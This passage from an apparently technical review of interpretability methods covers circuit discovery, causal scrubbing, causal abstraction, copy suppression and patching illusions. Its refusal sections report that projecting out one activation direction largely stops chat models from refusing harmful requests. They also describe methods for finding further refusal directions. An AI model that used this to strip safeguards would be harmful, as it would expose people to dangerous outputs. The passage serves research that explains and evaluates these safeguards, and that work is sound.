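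The difference can also go the other way, as the indirect-object circuit's share rose when Miller and colleagues kept only its specified connections. The two studies also used different measures, accuracy on copying in one and the logit difference between two names in the other. In both, though, connections outside the proposed explanation raised or lowered the source-level score.

### Several mechanisms or several descriptions?

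These results can be read to mean that no one can justifiably claim to have found "the mechanism". If many circuits meet the criteria, the evidence does not favour the one that a researcher happened to publish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. The paper adds that even someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

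The circuits may instead be partial descriptions of one larger mechanism. The copying results favour this reading. Removing any one of the 75 circuits almost eliminated copying, so the rest of the network probably did not contain a second, entirely separate circuit for it. The circuits must share some indispensable parts, and the edges found in most conditions involve the heads already known to carry out copying. Many of the remaining edges seem interchangeable, so small differences in the data can decide which of two equivalent edges ACDC keeps.

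Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence for separate mechanisms. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences. The sentences fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random variation between runs would not produce such a clean division. Wu and colleagues found that circuits similarly depended on templates in the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have any number of templates.

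Gao and colleagues trained networks with mostly zero weights, but this did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser networks, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the sparser networks may have been reusing the same few components across tasks.

This evidence is mainly about structure, and the copying experiments show that structure can mislead. Wu and colleagues do report a case in which they took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the patch encouraged singular verbs. Testing each template's circuits systematically on the other templates would show whether this is typical. The evidence also appears to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for reworded prompts in the table above, but that average did not include subject–verb agreement, and it compares circuits for whole data sets instead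 of single sentences.

The two readings are compatible in the toy network, where the circuit of A and C and the circuit of B and C each partly describe the same arrangement. A researcher who published either one as the mechanism would wrongly predict that the behaviour stops when that circuit's detector fails. For copying in Pythia, Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results do not show whether the network contains independent routes like these or whether the search has several ways to prune one route. Ablating chosen combinations of the circuits could distinguish the two possibilities.

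## How can one test what a circuit computes, and not only where it lies?

A circuit can contain the right components but be described wrongly. The indirect-object circuit would still score 87 per cent on the faithfulness test if Wang and colleagues had said that the S-inhibition heads count the letters in each name, because the test keeps everything those heads write, regardless of what it represents. Wang and colleagues checked their descriptions separately, for example by calculating what the name movers copy. A more general test would score a complete description of an algorithm against the network.

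### Swapping signals that should mean the same

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a test of what a circuit computes, called causal scrubbing. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, is based on the idea that if a signal means the same thing on two inputs, replacing its value on one input with its value on the other should not affect the behaviour. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each node of the algorithm to a node of the network.

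For example, a network might receive three numbers and answer true or false. Under the hypothesis, node P checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node Q checks whether the second is greater than 3, and node R answers true if either check succeeds. The third number is irrelevant. The table shows which signals one may swap between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) under this hypothesis.

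| Node | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: first number above 3 | True | True | Yes |
| Q: second number above 3 | True | False | No |
| R: P or Q | True | True | Yes |

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run:

1. Pick a reference input, here (5, 6, 7), and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output. R should be true, so pick a random input on which R is true, say (8, 0, 4).
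3. Move back to the nodes that feed R. On (8, 0, 4), P is true and Q is false. Pick a random input on which P is true, say (4, 1, 9), and a separate one on which Q is false, say (2, 3, 6).
4. Compute P from the 4 and Q from the 3. Fill in everything irrelevant from other random inputs.
5. Let R combine the results, and compare the network's answer with the correct answer for the reference input. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

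None of the original numbers is left, but if the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs true. Suppose that P actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6. The intact network still outputs true on (5, 6, 7) because Q's check succeeds. The scrubbed network receives a 4 at P and a 3 at Q, so it outputs false. A faithfulness test would miss this mistake in the hypothesis because P, Q and R are the right components.

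Chan and colleagues prove that causal scrubbing randomises the inputs as much as possible while each node of the algorithm still receives its usual combinations of values. They regard it as a generalisation of ablation. If a hypothesis lists which connections matter but not what they carry, causal scrubbing reduces to resampling everything outside the circuit.

### Loss recovered

To score a hypothesis, the researchers compare three average losses: the intact network's, the scrubbed network's and a baseline. The share of loss recovered is

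$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Their first test case was a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. For the baseline, they shuffled the correct answers among the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30.

The researchers believed the network reads each string from right to left and tracks the proportion of opening brackets between each position and the end. In a balanced string, this proportion is one half overall and at most one half at every position. For example, "())(" has equal numbers of both brackets, but the proportion at its last position is 1, so it is not balanced. In their account, head 0.0 computes the proportions, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the total, and head 2.1 checks every position.

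| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| 1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the total, and 2.1 checks every position | 0.52 | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% |
| 3. As 2, plus how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| 4. As 2, plus how 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| 5. Everything in 3 and 4 | 1.22 | 72% |
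| Correct answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% |

For hypothesis 5, the fraction recovered is (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 0.72. Each added detail permits more swaps, so a more specific hypothesis usually recovers less.

Part of Hypothesis 3 is that head 0.0 writes the proportion along a single direction. To test this, the researchers split the head's output into the value predicted from the proportion and an error term, then replaced the error term with one from a random string. The loss changed from 0.55 to 0.53, so the error term seems to carry nothing that heads 1.0 and 2.0 need.

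The first two hypotheses show that causal scrubbing hardly penalises a wrong feature that nearly always agrees with the right one. Hypothesis 1 gets the job of two heads partly wrong but still recovers 88 per cent, and Chan and colleagues say this result alone would not have revealed the mistake.

### Worse than a constant guess

The researchers later noted that the network scrubbed under the fullest hypothesis did worse than a program that ignored its input. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so a program that always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high.

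The choice of baseline hides this. The baseline pairs the intact network's answers with the wrong strings, and because the network is extremely confident, the resulting loss is so high that almost anything looks good by comparison. On this scale, the constant guess recovers 87 per cent. If the constant guess is used as the baseline instead, hypothesis 2 recovers 48 per cent and hypothesis 5 recovers −113 per cent.

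The fullest hypothesis still has some value, because the scrubbed network gave the right answer for 82 per cent of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right for about 74 per cent. The network's loss is high because it stays very confident when it is wrong. The researchers expected rescaling its outputs to be less confident to bring the loss well below that of the constant guess, but they did not report trying this.

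### Induction heads

Chan and colleagues also tested the standard account of induction heads in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Suppose "Dursley" appears early in a text and "Durs" appears again later. A previous-token head in the first layer copies "Durs" to the position of "ley". An induction head at the second "Durs" finds the matching copy, attends to "ley" and predicts it.

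The researchers gave the induction heads a different text from the rest of the network, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered. The percentages are not comparable with those for brackets because the baselines differ.

They first tested the three parts of the account separately. Restricting the heads' values to the current word recovered 90 per cent, restricting their keys to the output of the previous token head recovered 79 per cent, and restricting their queries to the current word recovered 51 per cent. Imposing all three at once recovered only 35 per cent.

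The researchers then revised the account. Allowing for the average attention of every first-layer head raised the figure to 62 per cent, and including the last three tokens raised it to 76. Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed in the queries and keys raised it to 91 per cent, but only because this made the hypothesis less specific. The researchers preferred two more specific versions, which recovered 86 and 89 per cent. The final version includes a rule for places where the previous token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks.

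A score means little without a statement of how much the hypothesis rules out, because the hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps and so recovers 100 per cent.

Chan and colleagues warned that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". A few months later, one of the researchers commented that their biggest regret about the project was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. The researcher said a middling score might mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but missing some minor factors, though they would have been inclined to accept one that scored 95 per cent. They suggested using the score to search for explanations but judging the results by their usefulness, for example in constructing inputs that fool the network.

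### False descriptions that pass

A low score counts against a hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still score well, most simply when two effects it omits cancel out. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the right token's logit, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that together add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head predicts the total of 10 exactly. They think such an exact match is unlikely by chance, but it could happen if researchers keep adding helpful components to a hypothesis until it predicts the right total.

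Errors can also cancel across inputs. Suppose a network adds up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is 2. Under the false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. Otherwise, the error is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers all of the loss.

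Comparing the losses input by input would expose this mistake, because the average error falls to 1 on inputs that end in 1 and rises to 3 on the others. Chan and colleagues still prefer averages, because some of what a network does on a single input is noise and they do not want to reject an explanation for failing to reproduce it. Their choice is reasonable for explaining why the network does well overall, but less so for explaining what it computes, since the network in this example does use the last number.

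Another objection is that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two methods that always give the same result. Suppose part of a network calculates whether $1/x < 1/y$ and the hypothesis labels that part "$x > y$". The two are equivalent on positive numbers, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score there. One reply is that the label correctly describes the part's result, which is all it claims to describe. To test how the network reaches that result, researchers can divide the part into smaller nodes and make a claim about each. A hypothesis that spelled out the steps of one sorting method would then fail on a network that used another. But the test shows that the label is correct only for the inputs tested. If $x$ is −1 and $y$ is 2, $1/x < 1/y$ is true and $x > y$ is false.

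A hypothesis can even supply information that the network lacks. Chan and colleagues describe a game in which a network is asked for the last digit, 0 or 1, of a scrambled version of a number. The network cannot do the scrambling, so it can only guess or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so it guesses. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know". The two kinds of round are equally common, so its average score is 0.25.

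Suppose someone proposes that the network computes the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces each hard round with a random round that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time, the substitute is an easy round in which the network happened to output that digit, so the scrubbed network scores 10. This raises the overall average to about 2.6. The correct answers came from the hypothesis, because it determined which rounds could be substituted.

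A version of this problem arose in the bracket experiments. When the researchers divided the input to head 2.1 into several terms and took each term from a different string, the loss recovered rose from 77 to 84 per cent, although the hypothesis had become more specific. They did not consider this a real improvement, because mixing the terms had obscured signals that contradicted the hypothesis.

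Chan and colleagues propose adding a critic, who may require the experimenter to preserve further relationships between signals, such as by taking all the terms from the same string. A sound hypothesis should keep its score whatever the critic chooses. This would catch all the counterexamples they give. The remedy is still incomplete, because they also let researchers rewrite a network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, and they do not know how to combine a hypothesis and a criticism that need incompatible graphs.

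### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, but an interchange intervention can also make swaps that should change it. On the input (1, 2, 7), P and Q are both false, so the example network answers false. If we replace the signal at P with its value from (8, 0, 4), where the first number is greater than 3, the algorithm's answer becomes true, and the network's answer should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

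The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The map is needed because a variable such as P may be spread over many neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a reversible function $\phi$ that converts an activation $h$ into new coordinates and assigns some of them to P. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and converts back:

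$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with P's coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations and similar linear maps because they assume that networks represent features as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

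Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. Their proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
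- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, if every input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's answer and output activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network.

The researchers learned such maps in practice for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task. In their algorithm, the answer depends on a variable that records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights. The researchers also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

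In the largest model, the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

On a task that involves comparing pairs of numbers, however, one of three candidate algorithms stayed near 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, but the result shows that a map may be hard to learn even when it is guaranteed to exist.

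Testing on new inputs can help detect memorisation. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map failed on the test sentences, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps also helps, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network represents the variable linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

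The result does not undermine every interchange intervention. Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the name signal by swapping the outputs of whole S-inhibition heads, without training a map that could have supplied the answer. The more freedom a map has, the more important it is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. In the Pythia experiments, only the linear maps gave clearly different results for trained and untrained networks.

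### One head on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* tests a description of a single attention head on general web text instead of a narrow task. The head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, is one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. According to the proposed description, the head suppresses any word that the network is about to copy from earlier in the text.

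The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In a simplified calculation of attention, for 95.7 per cent of the tokens, the head attends most to the token that the network is predicting.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this covers, the researchers deleted everything else that the head does. They applied two filters:

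- **Attention:** keep what the head reads from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the network is predicting most strongly, and replace the rest with averages.
- **Output:** of what the head writes after reading a token, keep only the part that lowers the logit of that same token.

They then compared the network's predictions with those of the intact network. If $D_{\text{filtered}}$ is the average KL divergence with both filters on, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output, the share explained is

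$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{filtered}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The attention filter alone preserved 95.2 per cent and the output filter alone 81.1 per cent, so most of the loss comes from restricting the head's output. The description works best where the head matters most, with 88.1 per cent preserved in the 1 per cent of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most.

Other measures give different figures. The filtered head keeps 82 per cent of its effect if the effect is measured by the average change in prediction loss, but only 45 per cent if it is measured by the average size of the change, ignoring direction. Head 10.7 worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves it, so errors can cancel in the first average but not in the second.

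No other head in the last three layers scored as high as 76.9 per cent, which supports the description. But the individual filters preserved more than half of the effect of many heads that are not known to suppress copying, so a score of 50 per cent from one filter is weak evidence for any particular function.

The test also selects which tokens the head can read but keeps the head's actual attention to them, so it does not check whether the description predicts how strongly the head attends. When the researchers recalculated attention using only the strength of the network's prediction for each token, the share fell to 25 per cent. Adjusting for related words and making one other change raised it to 61 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word.

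Part of the missing 23 per cent may be the same function, which the researchers described too narrowly. In 42 per cent of the cases examined, the word that the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most, but another word ranked first. In nine out of ten of these cases, that other word was closely related, such as "prison" when the head had attended to "prisons". The output filter removes much of this effect because it keeps only the suppression of the exact token.

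## Can a single feature or direction account for a behaviour?

Some explanations attribute a whole behaviour to one direction in the residual stream rather than to specific heads or connections. The best-known example is refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests.

### How to find a direction and test it

The simplest method needs a set of prompts $A$ that produce the behaviour and a set $B$ that do not. The researcher records the activation $h(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at one layer and token position, averages over each set and subtracts:

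$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} h(p).$$

The result is called a difference-of-means direction. Two interventions test it. With $\hat r$ for $r$ rescaled to length one, they are

$$\text{addition: } h' = h + \alpha r, \qquad \text{projection: } h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h.$$

Addition moves the activation along the direction by an amount set by $\alpha$. Projection sets the activation's component along the direction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

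Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the averages are (5, 1) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones, so $r$ is (3, 0). Adding $r$ to a harmless request's activation of (2, 4) gives (5, 4), whose first number is typical of harmful requests. Projecting $r$ out of a harmful request's activation of (6, 2) gives (0, 2), whose first number is below the harmless average of 2 and is perhaps a value that no prompt produces. Projection shares this weakness with zero ablation because it is zero ablation applied to one direction.

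Stopping a behaviour by projecting out a direction shows that the behaviour passes through that direction, and starting the behaviour by adding the direction shows that the direction can trigger it. Neither result shows which components write to the direction or read from it, or whether other routes to the behaviour exist. In the toy network with two detectors, the output of component C would pass both tests perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing about A or B from them.

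### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate a candidate for $r$ at every layer and several token positions, then kept the candidate that did best on separate prompts. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was projected out throughout the network, and they refused harmless requests when it was added at one layer. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

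The researchers conclude that the direction is "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. It is sufficient only in the looser sense described earlier, because adding it bypasses whatever computation normally determines whether the network refuses a request. They also chose each direction because it did well on these same two tests, and describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction.

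The meaning of the direction is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Removing it left most measures of general ability about the same, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. They note that some of the test's questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

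In the smallest model, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the user's instruction, which contains the harmful content. This begins to explain how the direction is produced, but only for that model.

### Cones and categories

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions by training them. They rewarded a direction for causing refusal when added, for preventing it when projected out, and for changing little else. They then trained several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at once so that every mixture

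$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

would work too. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added.

Perpendicular directions need not be independent. When the researchers projected out one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition. If $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $h_l^{-\mu}$ is the same activation when $\mu$ is projected out throughout the network, two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

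$$\cos(h_l, \lambda) = \cos(h_l^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h_l, \mu) = \cos(h_l^{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Training for this condition produced several directions that still affected refusal, each more weakly than the original. In a 2-billion-parameter model, their effects accumulated, and four of them together affected refusal more than the original direction did. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers produced no such gain.

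In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) again used differences of means, but computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The categories include hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

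Adding the directions hid these differences. The researchers tested three models on 200 prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma 2, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92 per cent. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had almost no effect in Qwen. The style of refusal did vary between directions. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

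Projecting out one category's direction, by contrast, stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals in Gemma 2 and 39 per cent in Llama 3. In Qwen it stopped 1 to 74 per cent, depending on the direction. A direction calculated from all 11 categories accounted for 70 to 87 per cent of refusals across the three models.

### One mechanism or several?

Joad and colleagues' results resemble the toy network's OR gate, because almost any one direction can trigger refusal, but removing one usually leaves most refusals in place. On this reading, each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, and all of these mechanisms lead to the same output.

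But a single mechanism could produce the same results. Suppose there is one shared refusal direction, and each category's direction is an equal mixture of it and something specific to that category, such as the topic of the prompts. If the specific parts are unrelated, any two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any category direction also adds some of the shared direction, and adding it more strongly makes up for the shared direction being only part of the mixture. Projecting out a category direction removes only half of a signal along the shared direction, and no setting can increase that fraction. When the directions for 11 categories are averaged, the specific parts mostly cancel, so projecting out the average leaves a twelfth of the signal.

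The same explanation could apply to cones. Suppose $r$ causes refusal and $u$ is a direction that no component reads, perpendicular to $r and equally long. Then $r + u$ and $r - u$ are perpendicular to each other, and both would cause refusal, as would every mixture of them, although only $r$ affects the behaviour.

Representational independence is better evidence for several mechanisms. If the new directions worked only because they contained some of the original, projecting out the original would weaken them, and their training penalised such weakening. However, Wollschläger and colleagues intervened along the original direction to generate the refusals and answers that the new directions were trained to reproduce. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

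The evidence is stronger that different refusal directions act through largely the same circuit. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, took three refusal directions, one computed as a difference of means and two trained, and traced how each affects later layers. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90 per cent of their edges, and a circuit found for one direction also worked for the others. For the difference-of-means direction, about 10 per cent of the edges recovered 85 per cent of the effect, and the remaining edges recovered almost none. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent.

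Cheng and colleagues also found that the added direction changes what attention heads copy much more than where they attend. Holding every head to its normal attention pattern reduced the direction's effect by only 9 per cent on average, whereas holding the values that the heads move reduced it by 64 per cent. Their circuits start at the layer where they add the direction, so the circuits can't show what produces the direction on an ordinary harmful request.

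*Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal just after it. They also found that a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. This suggests that refusal involves at least two steps, in which case a single direction near the end cannot fully describe it.

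The 2024 claim is therefore best supported as a claim about a bottleneck. In the models tested, much of refusal passes through a small set of directions that the same later components read. It is still unclear whether one mechanism or several write to those directions. Researchers could test this directly by finding the heads that write each category's direction, ablating those for one category, and checking whether the other kinds of refusal continue.

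### A refusal feature in multiple-choice questions

Preliminary work by Anthropic's interpretability team, published in *Circuits Updates* (2025), traces one refusal feature further into the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions the researchers gave it. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1 per cent).

Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50 per cent. A model that reliably picked the wrong answer to withhold the right one would score close to zero. The drop therefore suggests that the statement disrupts the choice instead of reversing it, which fits the mechanism Anthropic describes.

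Normally, certain attention heads select the answer. Their queries carry a feature for needing an answer, their keys carry a feature for "correct answer", and the match draws attention to the right option. These features come from a learned dictionary of recurring activation patterns. After a harmful statement, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases, so the network had mostly retained the answer. But the heads gave the two options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

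The researchers traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature in the heads' queries combines with harm-detection features in the keys to lower attention. At one typical head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Steering the feature down only in the queries of some middle-layer heads was enough to restore accuracy to 93 per cent, recovering about 87 per cent of the accuracy lost.

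The effect works through attention patterns, which hardly mattered in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The two results don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ, but they show that "the refusal feature" doesn't necessarily act the same way in every model and task.

### The missing seven points

Seven points is about nine questions, but the number of unrepaired questions could be about 18. If the heads' output were still effectively random on those 18, about half the answers would be right by luck, leaving nine wrong.

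The "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option in 7 per cent of cases, which is also about nine questions. These may be the same nine, which would mean that the steering repaired the heads but they then selected the wrong option. Anthropic leaves those cases to future work. Comparing the two lists would show whether they match, since two unrelated sets of nine out of 129 would share less than one question on average.

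Steering by subtracting a feature can also disturb other calculations. Applying the same steering to the questions without a harmful statement would test for this. If accuracy there falls from 100 to 93 per cent, the missing seven points were not caused by refusal. Varying the strength would show whether some questions need stronger or weaker steering.

A third possibility, which the interventions on harm detection give some reason to suspect, is that harm affects the answer by other routes. Reducing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answer, while increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that several features spread over many layers may detect harm. They also found that the part of the activation missing from their dictionary interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not worked out.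 Steering "refuse and redirect" down should weaken those interactions too, but would leave any refusal signal in the queries that the dictionary misses. A follow-up experiment could look for such a signal by replacing the queries on the nine questions with those from the same questions without the harmful statement. If the answers recover, the remaining problem is in the queries but outside the one feature.

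If "refuse and redirect" lowers attention by combining with signs of harm, as proposed, then steering it up on a harmless question should do little. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the feature affects the answer in some other way too. Using four options instead of two would also help, because avoiding the right answer and guessing would then give clearly different scores.

### When the intervention creates the path

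All these experiments assume that an intervention reveals a path the network already uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can fail when an experimenter patches only one direction of an activation. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one changes the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h\big)\,v,$$

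where $h_{\text{source}}$ comes from another prompt.

Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is the third plus twice the second. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, since it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, since it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

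Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network never uses this route, although the result makes it look like the place where the network stores its input. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected first value to change the dormant second value, which affects the output. Replacing both values completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.

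The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for the order of the names in the MLP layer that follows the S-inhibition heads, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the network prefers the wrong name on average.

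| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly helped the network choose the right name. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. The researchers even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

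The residual-stream direction is much more credible because Makelov and colleagues checked what writes to it and what reads from it. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

### The critics' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks work that a good method should find. They also argue that the test for illusions rules out good explanations. In the copying network, they took the direction that does carry the signal, removed its disconnected part, and found that the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, kept only 20 per cent of the effect.

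That figure depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45 instead of one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remainder would make the apparent illusion larger, but by the patching formula, rescaling it to length one restores the whole effect. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading direction. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and both remainders point along it. The test therefore cannot separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the two remainders can point in different directions there.

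Wu and colleagues object that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the network's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A logit difference can also halve without changing the answer, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer. In a separate fact-recall task, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction would probably not work on other facts.

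Part of the disagreement, as with the backup heads, is about what the explanation is for. Knowing about a dormant route helps to predict the effects of an intervention, but the route does nothing on ordinary prompts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this arithmetic, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer contributes about −55 per cent. The effect of patching the more credible residual-stream direction also exceeds that of patching the whole, by 17 points, so a larger effect does not prove that a direction is spurious.

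A trained direction can have a larger effect than replacing a model's entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training that rewards larger effects. In one small model, a direction trained this way in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the input. Changing only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess across 14 models.

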